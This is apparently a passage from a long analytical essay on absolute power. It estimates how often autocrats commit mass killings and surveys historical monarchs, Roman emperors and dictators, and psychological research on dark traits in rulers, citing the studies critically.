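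Butcher and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own list, using the four V-Dem regime types and allowing for income, population, wars and coups. The odds that a government would begin a targeted mass killing were about a quarter as high in electoral democracies as in closed autocracies. Electoral autocracies were about as dangerous as closed ones. The estimate for liberal democracies is so extreme and imprecise that the data probably contain no cases. The paper concludes that regime type "is not significantly associated" with killing by governments, although its own estimate for electoral democracies is significant at the 5% level. The odds of killing by rebels were about nine times as high in electoral democracies as in closed autocracies, so adding rebel and government killings together hides most of the difference between regimes.

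War and upheaval matter at least as much as the type of regime. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, found that genocide or politicide began during 35 (28%) of the 126 internal wars and regime collapses that started between 1955 and 1997. In regressions by Butcher and colleagues, each successful coup in a country was associated with roughly four times the odds that its government would start a targeted mass killing. Krain (1997), in *State-Sponsored Mass Murder*, found that involvement in civil war was the most consistent predictor, and that openings in the political order predicted killing better than the concentration of power did. An autocrat in a stable, peaceful country is much less likely to begin a massacre than one who is fighting part of his own population.

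### From a yearly rate to a risk per ruler

The Early Warning Project, a forecasting programme run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, counts a new mass killing when an armed group, governmental or not, deliberately kills at least 1,000 civilians in its own country within a year because they belong to a particular group. Its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) reports that this happens in about 1.4% of countries in an average year. *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities*, The Wire's account of the December 2025 edition, gives the historical rate as roughly one or two countries a year, or about 0.6% to 1.2% of the 168 countries assessed.

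To turn such a rate into a risk per ruler, call the yearly chance of a new mass killing p and the ruler's years in office T. The chance of getting through one year without a mass killing is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all T years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. So

chance of at least one mass killing = 1 − (1 − p)^T

At 1% a year, a ruler who stays nine years has a chance of 1 − 0.99^9, or about 8.6%.

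The 1% figure covers all countries, and the rate for autocracies should be higher. If half of all countries were autocracies, their rate would be at most 2.8%, which assumes that all the killings behind the 1.4% happened in autocracies.

| Yearly risk | Nine years in office | Thirty years in office |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6% | 26% |
| 1.4% | 12% | 34% |
| 2.8% | 23% | 57% |

The real figure for killing by autocrats must be well below this ceiling, because rebels and militias are responsible for many of these episodes. Transcend's *Conflict Trends* (2026), which republishes findings from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, puts deaths from deliberate violence against civilians in 2025 at almost 76,500, the most since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Governments killed almost 5,900 of them, and non-state forces in Sudan killed most of the rest. A rate of 1% to 2% a year for autocratic governments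 seems a fair guess. Over nine years, that comes to between 9% and 17% of rulers.

The risk also depends on the threshold used. Conley and Hazlett list 43 atrocities over about 75 years. If there had been 90 autocracies throughout, close to today's number, and their governments had committed every atrocity, the rate would be about 0.6% per autocracy per year, and the nine-year risk just under 6%. These figures are again upper limits, because the list includes atrocities by rebels and colonial powers.

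The formula also wrongly assumes that every ruler's country faces the same risk of mass killing every year. The Early Warning Project's *Methodology* links higher risk to factors including earlier mass killings, coup attempts in the past five years, a large population and heavy fighting. In the 2024 report, only Chad, Sudan, Myanmar and Pakistan had more than a 10% chance of a new mass killing within two years.

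Suppose that one ruler in twenty has a 20% chance of starting a mass killing each year and the other nineteen have no chance. The average risk is still 1% a year. But over nine years, about 87% of the dangerous rulers would start at least one mass killing. That is only 4.3% of all rulers, half of what the formula gives by assuming that every ruler has the same risk. The number of mass killings would be the same on average, because the dangerous rulers would often commit several each. Some states do commit several in practice. According to the Early Warning Project's *Ongoing Mass Killing*, separate campaigns by one armed group count as separate onsets, and the project's 2024 report listed three state-led mass killings under way at once in Myanmar.

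### A few regimes caused most of the deaths

Deaths are even more unevenly spread than onsets. In Easterly and colleagues' data, five episodes involving three countries account for 71% of everyone killed between 1820 and 1998: China in 1850–73, 1920–48 and 1949–53, the Soviet Union in 1930–38, and Germany in 1933–45. China had several different governments in those years. The calculation excludes Cambodia and Rwanda because their income or democracy figures are incomplete.

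With a distribution like this, the average may not describe any actual ruler. If one ruler in a hundred kills 10 million people and the others kill no one, the average is 100,000 deaths per ruler. Counting rulers is no better, because it gives a general who massacres 1,000 villagers the same weight as Stalin. The number of people the next autocrat can be expected to kill depends on how likely he is to be one of the very worst. The record since 1820 includes only a handful of such cases, so an estimate of that chance could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

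The rulers who killed the most people also ruled very large populations. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that governed Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, killed far fewer people than Stalin or Mao. But the historian Ben Kiernan, cited by Tufts University, estimates that 1.67 million people died, or 21% of the Cambodian population.

Rummel produced the best-known totals for killing by governments, which he called democide. He included genocide, political murder, deaths in labour camps and famines that rulers caused on purpose. He put the total at about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, and attributed only around 2 million of these deaths to democracies. He summed this up in the slogan "power kills; absolute power kills absolutely".

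Rummel gathered published estimates for each country, whatever their quality, and chose a figure within the range. Critics object that bad estimates of atrocities tend to be too high, so a middle figure will be too high as well. Rummel attributed about 39 million deaths to Soviet labour camps. Camp records opened to historians after the Soviet Union collapsed show fewer than 2 million deaths in Stalin's camps and labour colonies, and scholars who consider the records incomplete mostly propose a few million. In 2004 the historian Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's figures for Tito's Yugoslavia and found them badly inflated, partly because Rummel had relied on claims by hostile émigrés.

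Anderton and Brauer (2019) conservatively estimate that mass atrocities have killed about 100 million people since 1900, a period that includes three decades Rummel's figure leaves out. But even if all of Rummel's Soviet and Chinese figures were several times too high, dictatorships would still have killed more people than democracies.

Rummel's totals also changed substantially when he changed his mind about particular cases. After reading a new biography of Mao in 2005, he decided that Mao had knowingly let people starve during the Great Leap Forward, and added 38 million deaths. After reading about the Congo, he raised his estimate for colonial rule from under 1 million to 50 million. These two revisions increased his twentieth-century total by half, to 262 million.

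### Killing to defeat rivals

Eelco van der Maat, a political scientist at Leiden University, argues in *Genocidal Consolidation* (2020) that some rulers kill in order to complete their power, whereas Rummel's slogan implies that rulers kill most once their power is complete. A dictator often can't arrest a dangerous rival, because the rival has his own troops, officials and home region. A campaign against a group of civilians, who may never have threatened the dictator, gives him a pretext for arming militias and promoting men who owe their positions to him. He can then send these men into districts that the rival controls. The rival's followers have to join in the violence or reveal their disloyalty, and once enough of them have changed sides or died, the dictator can safely remove the rival.

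This would explain why massacres so often follow coups and why some regimes attack people who cannot fight back. Cambodia fits the pattern fairly well. Pol Pot purged commanders of his own movement throughout his rule, and some of them fled to Vietnam. According to Tufts University, the worst slaughter came in his last six months in power, near the Vietnamese border, where he suspected local leaders of treason.

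Van der Maat finds that, in autocracies since 1945, killing of this kind tends to occur alongside signs of conflict within the elite. But such conflict is hard to observe from outside, and a purge can be a result of mass violence as well as its purpose. Leaders' personalities and ideologies also help explain whom they kill. If Van der Maat is right about even a good part of the cases, rulers are most dangerous while they are still fighting for control, and it would be a mistake to apply the same yearly risk to one who has already won.

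### The Great Leap Forward and deaths by policy

Mao Zedong already held power when he launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and merge its farms into huge communes. The famine that followed killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, and many scholars put the toll at about 30 million. It is probably the largest loss of life any government has caused in peacetime, yet most of the lists above leave it out. Butcher and colleagues count only direct killing by an armed force. In an earlier version of Conley and Hazlett's list, the World Peace Foundation included people who starved in camps but tried to exclude deaths from the general conditions a perpetrator had created.

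In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that the countryside kept enough food on average to prevent a severe famine. They also found that more people died in regions that grew more food per head, although in normal years fewer people die there. They attribute this to how the state collected grain, because it set each region's quota in advance, based on the expected harvest, and took a larger share from more productive regions.

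Suppose each person needs 100 units of grain. A fertile region expects to grow 200 units per person and must hand over 100. A poor region expects to grow 120 and must hand over 20. If the harvests come in as expected, people in both regions keep 100. If both harvests fall by a fifth while the quotas stay the same, the fertile region grows 160 and keeps 60, and the poor region grows 96 and keeps 76. People go hungry in both regions, and more so in the fertile one, even though the two regions together still grow more than their people need.

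A government that learned of the shortfall and cut its demands could have prevented much of the famine. But local officials had reported enormous harvests to please their superiors, and when the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Historians still argue about how much Mao knew and when, but the famine counts as malevolent rule whatever his motives or mistakes were.

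The economist Amartya Sen claims that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He argues that famines are fairly easy to prevent if a government notices them early and wants to act. In a democracy, a free press reports the first deaths, and ministers who ignore them risk losing the next election. A famine in Bengal killed around 3 million people in 1943, under British rule, and India has had no comparable famine since independence.

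Sen's critics point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. The political scientist Olivier Rubin argues from such cases that elections and newspapers gave much less protection than Sen's theory predicts. Sen's defenders can reply that these disasters were small by historical standards or that the democracies were not functioning properly. The second reply risks making Sen's claim true by definition if the famine is the only evidence that a democracy wasn't working. The evidence supports the weaker claim that none of the twentieth-century famines that killed millions happened under a government the victims could vote out.

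Sen himself has pointed out how little this covers. In 1989 he and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India had almost 4 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's ordinary death rate, so every eight years poor nutrition and poor health care killed as many extra people in India as the famine had killed in China. Chinese mortality had fallen steeply under the same party that caused the famine, and voters and journalists in India had not forced their governments to match that fall. How Mao's rule compares with India's governments therefore depends on whether one counts only the famine or all early deaths over thirty years.

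### Killing in the colonies

Leopold II of Belgium was a constitutional king at home, where he needed ministers and a parliament to act. From 1885 he was also the absolute sovereign of the Congo Free State, which belonged to him personally. His agents there forced villagers to gather wild rubber and held women hostage until the men delivered their quotas. His soldiers killed or mutilated people in villages that fell short. Many more died of hunger and epidemics. Nobody took a proper census before the 1920s, so estimates of the population loss range from about 1 million to more than 10 million. The journalist Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) popularized the figure of 10 million.

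Leopold II ruled Belgium with constraints and the Congo without them in the same years, which comes close to an experiment. Belgians got railways, factory laws and a wider franchise under him. The contrast is hard to explain by his character, and it suggests that the constraints explain much of the difference. But the case also suggests that a constitutional state is not safe for everyone in its power. Belgium's parliament had allowed Leopold to take the Congo and lent him money to run it. Parliament took the colony away from him only in 1908, after an international campaign, and forced labour continued under Belgian rule.

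Other constitutional states also killed on a large scale without an absolute king. Easterly and colleagues cite the killing of indigenous peoples by the democratic governments of Australia, Canada and the United States. In their nineteenth-century data, more democratic countries were more likely to commit mass killings (correlation 0.42), largely because these countries were conquering colonies. In the twentieth century the correlation reversed, to −0.16. They observe that the victims of most massacres by democracies, including massacres at home, could not vote.

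Rule by a foreign parliament was concentrated rule for people without a vote, since they could neither stop nor remove it. How researchers classify colonies therefore affects the comparison between regimes. The Congo's dead, up to 10 million people, count toward the record of parliamentary government if researchers assign them to Belgium, or toward that of autocracy if they assign them to Leopold.

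## The record of kings, emperors and Roman dictators

Nearly all the autocrats counted so far governed after 1800, and many of them had to fight or scheme for power. In the older monarchies of Europe, most rulers inherited the throne, which could pass to an heir of any ability or age. Hereditary monarchs are therefore better evidence of how people use great power when they have not struggled to get it. They were still not ordinary people, since their families raised them at court and expected them to rule.

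### Woods's ratings of European monarchs

The largest set of judgements on such rulers comes from Frederick Adams Woods, a biologist who lectured at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *The Influence of Monarchs* (1913), he used reference books and national histories covering 13 states between 987 and 1801. He gave each ruler a plus for high mental ability, a minus for low ability, or a plus-minus if neither was clear. He graded the condition of the state in each reign the same way, based on its finances, armed forces, trade, farming, territory, public order, political liberty, prestige and living conditions. He left out science, education and the arts.

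The economists Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, used the 339 reigns for which both marks exist.

| Woods's mark | Ability of the ruler | Condition of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | 123 (36%) | 143 (42%) |
| Plus-minus | 88 (26%) | 92 (27%) |
| Minus | 128 (38%) | 104 (31%) |

The two marks tend to go together, with a correlation of about 0.6, and Woods concluded that able monarchs had made their states prosper.

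He had strong reasons to want this result. McCann and Fiorito (2025), in *An "American Galton"*, describe him as a central figure in American eugenics who thought that intelligence and morality were mostly inborn and that royal families were naturally superior. He wrote that if inborn differences between kings mattered as much as he believed, "the master key of history is heredity". He wanted history to become "impartial, cold, and statistical", but McCann and Fiorito point out that he had no fixed rule for turning historians' adjectives into marks, which left him a lot of discretion.

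The greater danger is that Woods rated rulers by their results. A king whose armies win looks clever, and the historians Woods read already knew how each reign had ended. Woods considered whether events had made the kings rather than the reverse. He replied that a state's fortunes usually turned soon after a ruler died, that royal ability matched ancestry, and that states tended to do badly when no monarch was in charge. Of 66 regencies and interregnums, he marked 36 as minus and 18 as plus. But these replies depend on his own marks.

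Woods also argued that errors in his marks made his conclusion safer, because careless marking makes a real relationship look weaker. This is true of random errors. But if he thought a king abler because the state had prospered, his errors would make the two marks correlate even if the king had no influence. Woods acknowledged that his argument fails if the errors favour the result, but he didn't show that his errors were neutral.

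For Ottinger and Voigtländer's *Supplement to History's Masters*, a research assistant used encyclopedias to rate 171 of the rulers without consulting Woods. The assistant gave the same mark as Woods in 98 cases and the opposite mark in 20, a correlation of about 0.5. So Woods's marks weren't arbitrary, but this check can't rule out hindsight, since encyclopedia writers also know which kings succeeded.

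### Royal inbreeding as a natural experiment

To avoid hindsight bias, Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding among royal houses, which had married relatives for centuries. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for the child of first cousins, 12.5% for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for the child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain, who died in 1700, had a coefficient of 25.36%. His parents were uncle and niece, but their families had intermarried so often that he was more inbred than a child of siblings. He began to talk at four and to walk at eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, who took the Spanish throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9%, and Spain did well under him.

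Inbreeding works as a kind of lottery here because heirs took the throne whatever their ability, and nobody at the time knew that marriages between relatives could harm the children's minds. Ottinger and Voigtländer had the coefficient for 238 of the monarchs. They estimated how much worse inbred monarchs scored for ability and how much worse their states did, and then divided:

effect of ability = (fall in state performance) ÷ (fall in ability)

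They measured both in standard deviations, a unit for the typical distance from the average. One standard deviation more inbreeding lowered ability by 0.314 and the state's mark by 0.253, so one standard deviation more ability raised the state's mark by

0.253 ÷ 0.314 ≈ 0.81.

The same method applied to other outcomes gives about 16% more territory and 14% more people in the state's towns. Woods's minus and plus ratings are about 2.3 standard deviations apart so, taken at face value, a state with an able monarch ended the reign about 44% larger than it would have under an incapable one. Many of these states began small, so a modest conquest could be a large percentage gain.

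Some of this evidence doesn't depend on Woods's ratings, so it is the best answer to the worry that he rated kings by their results. One standard deviation more inbreeding was associated with about 5% less territory by the end of the reign. The inbreeding figures come from family trees and the territory figures from maps.

Ottinger and Voigtländer also argue that his prejudices would have biased his marks against their finding, because he expected marriages within successful dynasties to produce better rulers. This is only partly right. McCann and Fiorito quote passages from his 1906 book on royal heredity in which he blamed intermarriage for the "degeneracy" of the Spanish house and for passing its disorders on to the French. His marks for those families may therefore be biased in favour of the finding.

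The method would also fail if dynasties in trouble were more likely to marry relatives, because the state's weakness would then have led to the king's inbreeding rather than the reverse. Ottinger and Voigtländer tested this by using only the inbreeding built up in earlier generations, not how closely the king's parents were related, and got similar results. Inbreeding might also have harmed states by making kings sickly or unstable. The two estimated that about three-quarters of its effect came through mental ability and a much smaller part through temperament, and found no sign of an effect through physical traits such as height or strength.

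### Able kings and good kings

An able king could still be cruel. Woods tried to rate ability without regard to moral character, and a state that gains territory usually takes it from another. Under Maria Theresa, Austria lost Silesia to Prussia but took enough land from Poland to end 7% larger, which counts as a success in these data. Able monarchs also gained townspeople mostly by acquiring towns, and the towns they already had grew no faster.

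Able monarchs also did better on outcomes closer to what subjects would have cared about. They fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles, and living conditions and public order tended to improve under them. In the six states with usable income estimates, one standard deviation more ability went with about 0.2 percentage points more growth in income per person each year. If this holds, people would be about 9% richer after a reign of average length (19 years) under an able ruler than under an incapable one. But income figures for these centuries rest on many assumptions, and Ottinger and Voigtländer call this part of their work exploratory.

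In a simple comparison without the inbreeding method, rulers' ability accounts for only 7% of the variation in their states' territorial gains and losses.

### When parliaments checked the king

Ottinger and Voigtländer graded the limits on monarchs each year, using Polity's seven-point scale of executive constraints. They classed a monarch as constrained if the grade averaged above 4 from ten to five years before the reign. Among unconstrained monarchs, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability added about 14% to territory and 16% to urban population. Among constrained monarchs, the estimated effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. England did better under abler monarchs before 1600, but this link disappeared afterwards, when Parliament grew stronger.

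If this is right, a parliament protected a country from a foolish king but also limited how much it gained from a wise one. That looks like a good tradeoff for people who couldn't choose their king, at least if foolish kings did more damage than wise ones could repair.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, however, because only about 5% of the reigns, or around 17, count as constrained. Taken literally, the estimates imply that constrained monarchs gained about 4.5% more territory for each standard deviation of inbreeding, which is implausible and probably due to the small sample. In the simple comparison, ability mattered as much for urban population under constrained monarchs as under the others. But Ottinger and Voigtländer found the same pattern as in their main result when they measured constraint by how often parliaments met. Parliaments probably did reduce the effect of a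 king's ability, but these data can't show by how much.

### Rome's good emperors

The most famous run of good absolute rulers lasted from AD 96 to 180. Nerva, Trajan, Hadrian, Antoninus Pius and Marcus Aurelius ruled the Roman Empire in turn, and power passed from each to the next without a war. The historian Edward Gibbon, writing in 1776, thought that humanity had never been happier than during this period. Marcus's son and successor, Commodus, neglected the government, executed senators and fought in the arena as a gladiator.

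Nerva, Trajan, Hadrian and Antoninus Pius each adopted his successor as a son. The Florentine official and political writer Niccolò Machiavelli drew a general rule from this in his *Discourses on Livy*, written in the 1510s. He claimed that emperors who inherited by birth were all bad except Titus, and that those who came to power by adoption were all good. The idea is attractive because a ruler who adopts can choose an heir for his talent instead of having to accept whatever son he has.

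But Nerva, Trajan and Hadrian adopted heirs because they had no sons, and Antoninus because his had died. Marcus, who had a living son, left him the empire. The adopting emperors also did not choose freely. Nerva picked Trajan after his own guards had mutinied, when he badly needed the support of a general with an army. Some Romans suspected that Trajan's wife had arranged Hadrian's adoption when her husband was dying or already dead. Hadrian's first choice died before him, and he then adopted Antoninus on condition that Antoninus adopt Marcus. The famous run of good emperors therefore depends on about three decisions, too few to support a general rule. Adoption also gave Rome Nero, whom Claudius preferred to his own son.

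The reputation of these emperors comes largely from senators, who cared a great deal about how an emperor treated them. Pliny the Younger praised Trajan in a speech that Trajan attended. Cassius Dio, a senator under Commodus, recalled chewing laurel leaves to stop himself laughing when the emperor waved a severed ostrich head at the Senate. Hadrian's reign began with the execution of four leading senators, and after his death the Senate almost refused to declare him a god. Senators saw Domitian, Nerva's predecessor, as the model of a tyrant, yet even the hostile biographer Suetonius conceded that provincial governors had never been more honest than under him.

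A count of good emperors based on the literary sources mostly identifies those who got on with the Senate. Peasants and slaves left almost no record of what they thought of any of these men. The people of Judaea would hardly have called Hadrian benevolent, because his armies crushed a revolt there in the 130s and devastated the country. Dio gives 580,000 killed in the fighting alone, though such ancient figures are unreliable. Still, the good years also benefited people outside the Senate. Peace between rival Roman armies helped almost everyone, and inscriptions record Trajan's payments to feed children in Italian towns.

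### The dictatorship of the Roman Republic

Before the emperors, the Roman Republic could give one man great power for a short time. In an emergency, the Senate asked a consul, one of the two heads of state elected each year, to name a dictator for a particular task, such as commanding an army, holding elections or hammering a ritual nail into a temple wall. The dictator outranked every other magistrate until he finished the task, for six months at most.

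Roman tradition records roughly 80 dictatorships between about 500 and 202 BC. The most celebrated dictator, Cincinnatus, supposedly left his plough in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after about two weeks. Many of the early stories are partly legend, but ancient writers name no dictator from these three centuries who kept the office by force. Lucius Manlius came closest to abusing it. He was appointed in 363 BC to hammer in a ritual nail, but he began raising troops for a war. The tribunes, officials who protected the common people, made him resign, and one later prosecuted him.

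The office then lapsed for 120 years. In 82 BC the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war and had an assembly appoint him dictator, with no time limit, to remake the constitution. He posted lists of his enemies, whom anyone could kill for a reward. He resigned within about three years. Julius Caesar was dictator for only eleven days in 49 BC, but he took the office again the next year, then for ten years in 46 BC, and finally for life, a few weeks before his assassination.

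When something has never happened in n cases, a common rule of thumb puts its true rate below about 3/n. For 80 dictatorships, that gives

3 ÷ 80 ≈ 4%.

In 82 BC, this figure would have been a very poor basis for predicting whether the next dictator would respect the limits of the office. Sulla held the old title without the restraints that had made the office safe. Earlier dictators had a deadline, and the consuls, tribunes and Senate stayed in place and could oppose them and take over when they left. Their soldiers were citizens who mostly had farms to go back to, and a dictator who wanted to stay in power would have had to persuade them to fight their own city. By Sulla's time, many soldiers were poor men who served for years and relied on their general for land when they retired, and Sulla's army had already marched on Rome for him.

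Machiavelli argued that the dictatorship had served Rome well, and that the harm came from men who took power for themselves or held it too long. He contrasted the dictatorship with the decemvirs, ten men whom the Romans elected in 451 BC to write down the laws. The decemvirs governed without consuls, tribunes or any right of appeal, and a second board of ten stayed on after its term until a popular revolt removed it. Both offices were lawful, so Machiavelli concluded that even lawfully granted power has to be brief, and that other officials have to remain in place to watch the man who holds it. He blamed the fall of the Republic partly on long military commands, which made soldiers loyal to their general instead of the Senate.

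His claim about soldiers fits Sulla and Caesar well, though his evidence for the decemvirs comes mainly from Livy, who wrote more than four centuries after them. The claim also implies that the old dictatorship was not concentrated rule, because other people could stop the dictator. The dictators who resigned probably couldn't have kept their power, so their long record of resignations is weak evidence that people with unchecked power will give it up.

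### Joseph II and the limits of reform by decree

Historians use the term enlightened absolutism for the rule of eighteenth-century monarchs who tried to carry out Enlightenment ideas without giving up their authority. Joseph II, who governed the Habsburg lands alone from 1780 to 1790, went furthest. He let Protestants and Orthodox Christians worship, lifted many restrictions on Jews, and closed about 700 monasteries to fund parishes and other public purposes. He gave serfs in Bohemia the right to marry, move away and learn a trade without their lord's permission. In 1789 he ordered that peasants should keep about 70% of what their land produced, and that the lord and the state should share the rest.

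Joseph is one of the better candidates for a ruler with benevolent motives. He worked himself to exhaustion and took little for himself. But he rarely waited for anyone to agree with him. He made German the language of administration in Hungary, overrode the old charters of the Austrian Netherlands (now mostly Belgium) and joined an expensive war against the Ottoman Empire. By the end of 1789, the Austrian Netherlands had thrown out his troops and Hungary was close to revolt. He withdrew most of his Hungarian reforms weeks before his death, and his brother and successor, Leopold II, cancelled the new land tax within months.

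Religious toleration and the peasants' personal freedom survived Joseph, but the reform that would have cost landowners the most did not. Many peasants still owed their lords unpaid labour until the revolution of 1848. This complicates the case for constraints on rulers, because such limits protect the people who can use them, and in Hungary those were mainly landowners. The nobles who resisted Joseph were defending local rights against an autocrat, but they were also defending their income at the expense of the peasant majority, who had little say on either side.

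Frederick II of Prussia, who reigned from 1740 to 1786, disturbed his nobles much less. He practised religious toleration and ended most judicial torture, but he left serfdom largely in place on noble estates. He began his reign by invading Silesia. That conquest helped cause the Seven Years' War, which may have killed a tenth of his subjects. Woods wrote of Frederick's "great success", which is accurate if success is measured by territory.

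### Why no reliable share of good rulers emerges

Woods judged that the state did well in 42% of the reigns in his table and badly in 31%. These figures can't give the share of monarchs who were benevolent in outcome, because he didn't say what he was comparing each reign with, and he counted armies and prestige as well as how the people lived.

The shares for ability are somewhat more reliable, although they too need adjusting. Ottinger and Voigtländer could identify no individual ruler in 24 of the 339 reigns, and Woods treated a regency in non-royal hands as if a weak monarch were on the throne. If he therefore gave all 24 a minus, he rated 39% of the remaining 315 rulers able and 33% incapable. Woods may also have been a harsh judge. In the 37 cases where he and the research assistant differed by one step, the assistant gave the higher grade 27 times. A reasonable estimate is that between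 a third and two-fifths of these monarchs struck later readers as clearly able, and a similar or slightly smaller share as clearly incapable.

The share of Roman emperors considered good depends on where the count starts. Five of the six emperors from Nerva to Commodus have good reputations, not counting Marcus's co-emperor Lucius Verus. If the count starts with Augustus, it adds 11 emperors, of whom ancient writers usually judged only Augustus, Vespasian and Titus to be good. That makes eight out of 17. Those eight ruled for about 136 of the 218 years, or 62%. Joseph and Frederick can't help estimate how often rulers were good, because historians remember them for being unusual.

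A defensible estimate of the share of these rulers who were benevolent would require evidence of how ordinary subjects lived in every reign, and for most of these centuries that evidence probably no longer exists.

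## Who reaches absolute power and how it changes them

Unlike most of the kings Woods graded, modern autocrats have usually had to win power by plotting, fighting or climbing through a party for decades. Autocrats may have so often treated their people badly because this struggle favours those who are already ruthless. Another possible explanation is that power makes even decent people worse.

Both explanations fit the record of cruel rulers, but they lead to different predictions about an absolute ruler chosen by lottery. If rulers have been cruel because cruel people are more likely to gain power, the lottery winner will probably be about as decent as anyone else and stay that way. If power corrupts, he will start out that way but get worse. Power might also leave his character unchanged but remove his reasons for restraining himself. He would then behave as he always would have if nobody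 could stop him, which may be worse than his neighbours expect.

### Dark traits

Psychologists who study ruthless people mostly measure four traits, which they call the dark tetrad. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann 2020, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes them. Machiavellian people manipulate and deceive others for their own ends and care little about morality. Narcissists overestimate their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopathic people are bold, callous and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy causing pain.

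People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. Some psychologists therefore propose a single "dark factor" behind all four, much as general intelligence may lie behind scores on different mental tests. The traits are matters of degree, fairly stable over a person's life, and partly genetic. *What is malevolence?* points out that someone with these traits can still have moral convictions, so a ruler's sincere belief in his cause doesn't show that he lacks them.

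Althaus and Baumann argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had these traits to an extreme degree, and that this helps explain how much harm they did. Stalin repeatedly turned on old friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners. Some of their other evidence is weaker. The story that Hitler loved to watch a film of the 1944 plotters being hanged comes from his armaments minister, Albert Speer, who spent much of his later life distancing himself from Hitler. Their evidence that Mao enjoyed torture comes from a biography that many historians of China consider one-sided, the same 2005 book that changed Rummel's mind about the Chinese famine. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge a problem of hindsight, since biographers look harder for signs of cruelty in a ruler who killed millions than in other rulers.

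Researchers can't give personality tests to dead dictators, and the tests might not detect dangerous traits in living ones. Most tests are questionnaires that ask people about themselves, so a clever liar can pass. Clinicians more often use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, in which a trained interviewer scores 20 items from 0 to 2, and researchers usually count a total of 30 or more as psychopathy. But much of the checklist concerns impulsiveness, sudden anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that callous people who control their impulses are more dangerous, and these people tend to stay out of the prisons where psychologists do much of their research. Such people can also fool experienced politicians. Churchill once said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong to trust Stalin.

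### How strongly would power have to select?

Suppose that 1% of people have some dangerous trait, and that the trait makes a person *k* times as likely to become an absolute ruler. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, then gives

odds that a ruler has the trait = odds that anyone has it × *k*.

If 1% of people have the trait, the odds are 1 to 99. With *k* = 10, the odds for a ruler are 10 to 99, so the share of rulers with the trait is

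10 ÷ (10 + 99) ≈ 9.2%.

| How much the trait multiplies the odds of ruling | Share of rulers who have it |
|---|---|
| 1 (no advantage) | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 9.2% |
| 50 | 34% |
| 99 | 50% |

Even a very large advantage, such as tenfold, leaves ten rulers in eleven without the trait. So selection for a rare trait can't explain a fault that most autocrats share, unless the trait gives an extraordinary advantage in the struggle for power. But it could well explain a rare and extreme kind of ruler, and a few such rulers account for most of the deaths in the historical record.

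The best-known direct estimate of such a multiplier comes from business. In 2010 Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare, the checklist's designer, reported scores for 203 corporate managers and executives. Eight of them (3.9%) scored at least 30. If about 1% of the general population would score that high, the multiplier is about 4. But companies had picked these managers for development programmes, so they weren't a random sample, and with only eight cases the true share could be from about 2% to 8%.

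Larger reviews suggest a smaller advantage. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 samples in 2019 and found that more psychopathic people were only slightly more likely to become leaders and were slightly less effective as leaders.

Even a weak correlation between psychopathy and the ability to win power could make highly psychopathic people several times more common among rulers than in the general population. If both traits follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.1 (where 1 would be a perfect match), and rulers come from the top one in a million in ability to win power, about 3.3% of rulers would belong to the most psychopathic 1% of the population. With a correlation of 0.2, the share would be about 8.6%, which is close to the tenfold multiplier. Studies of ordinary managers therefore can't rule out strong selection for psychopathy among dictators, but they can't establish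 it either, because nobody knows whether the same correlation holds at such extremes.

The evidence from elections is mixed. Alessandro Nai, a political scientist at the University of Amsterdam, found that candidates whom experts rated as more psychopathic tended to win more votes, as did more conscientious ones. In Belgium, less agreeable politicians tended to be more successful. But Danish politicians scored higher than Danish voters on honesty and humility, although the politicians rated themselves, which is a poor measure of honesty.

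The route to power probably matters more than any of these averages. Althaus and Baumann argue that where the rule of law has broken down, people who hesitate to murder or betray their rivals are at a considerable disadvantage. If so, the multiplier is highest for warlords, lower for party leaders and lowest for crown princes. Comparing usurpers with heirs could test this in principle, but heirs usually also have a stronger claim to the throne and fewer rivals to fear, so a difference in cruelty could come from their situation.

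### What experts think of strongmen

*The peculiar personality of strongmen*, by Nai and Toros (2020), compares politicians who have autocratic tendencies with other candidates. After each of 81 elections between 2016 and 2019, about six scholars of the country's politics rated each main candidate's personality from 0 to 4. Nai and Toros then picked out 14 right-wing leaders whom observers often describe as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump.

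| Trait | 14 strongmen | 143 other candidates | 59 of those on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |

Nai and Toros understate the gaps. They give the difference in psychopathy as 0.67 standard deviations, but their formula assumes two groups of equal size. With groups of 14 and 143 people, the same test result implies a gap of nearly 1.2 standard deviations. Part of the gap reflects ideology, because the experts, who leaned slightly to the left, also gave other right-wing candidates fairly high scores.

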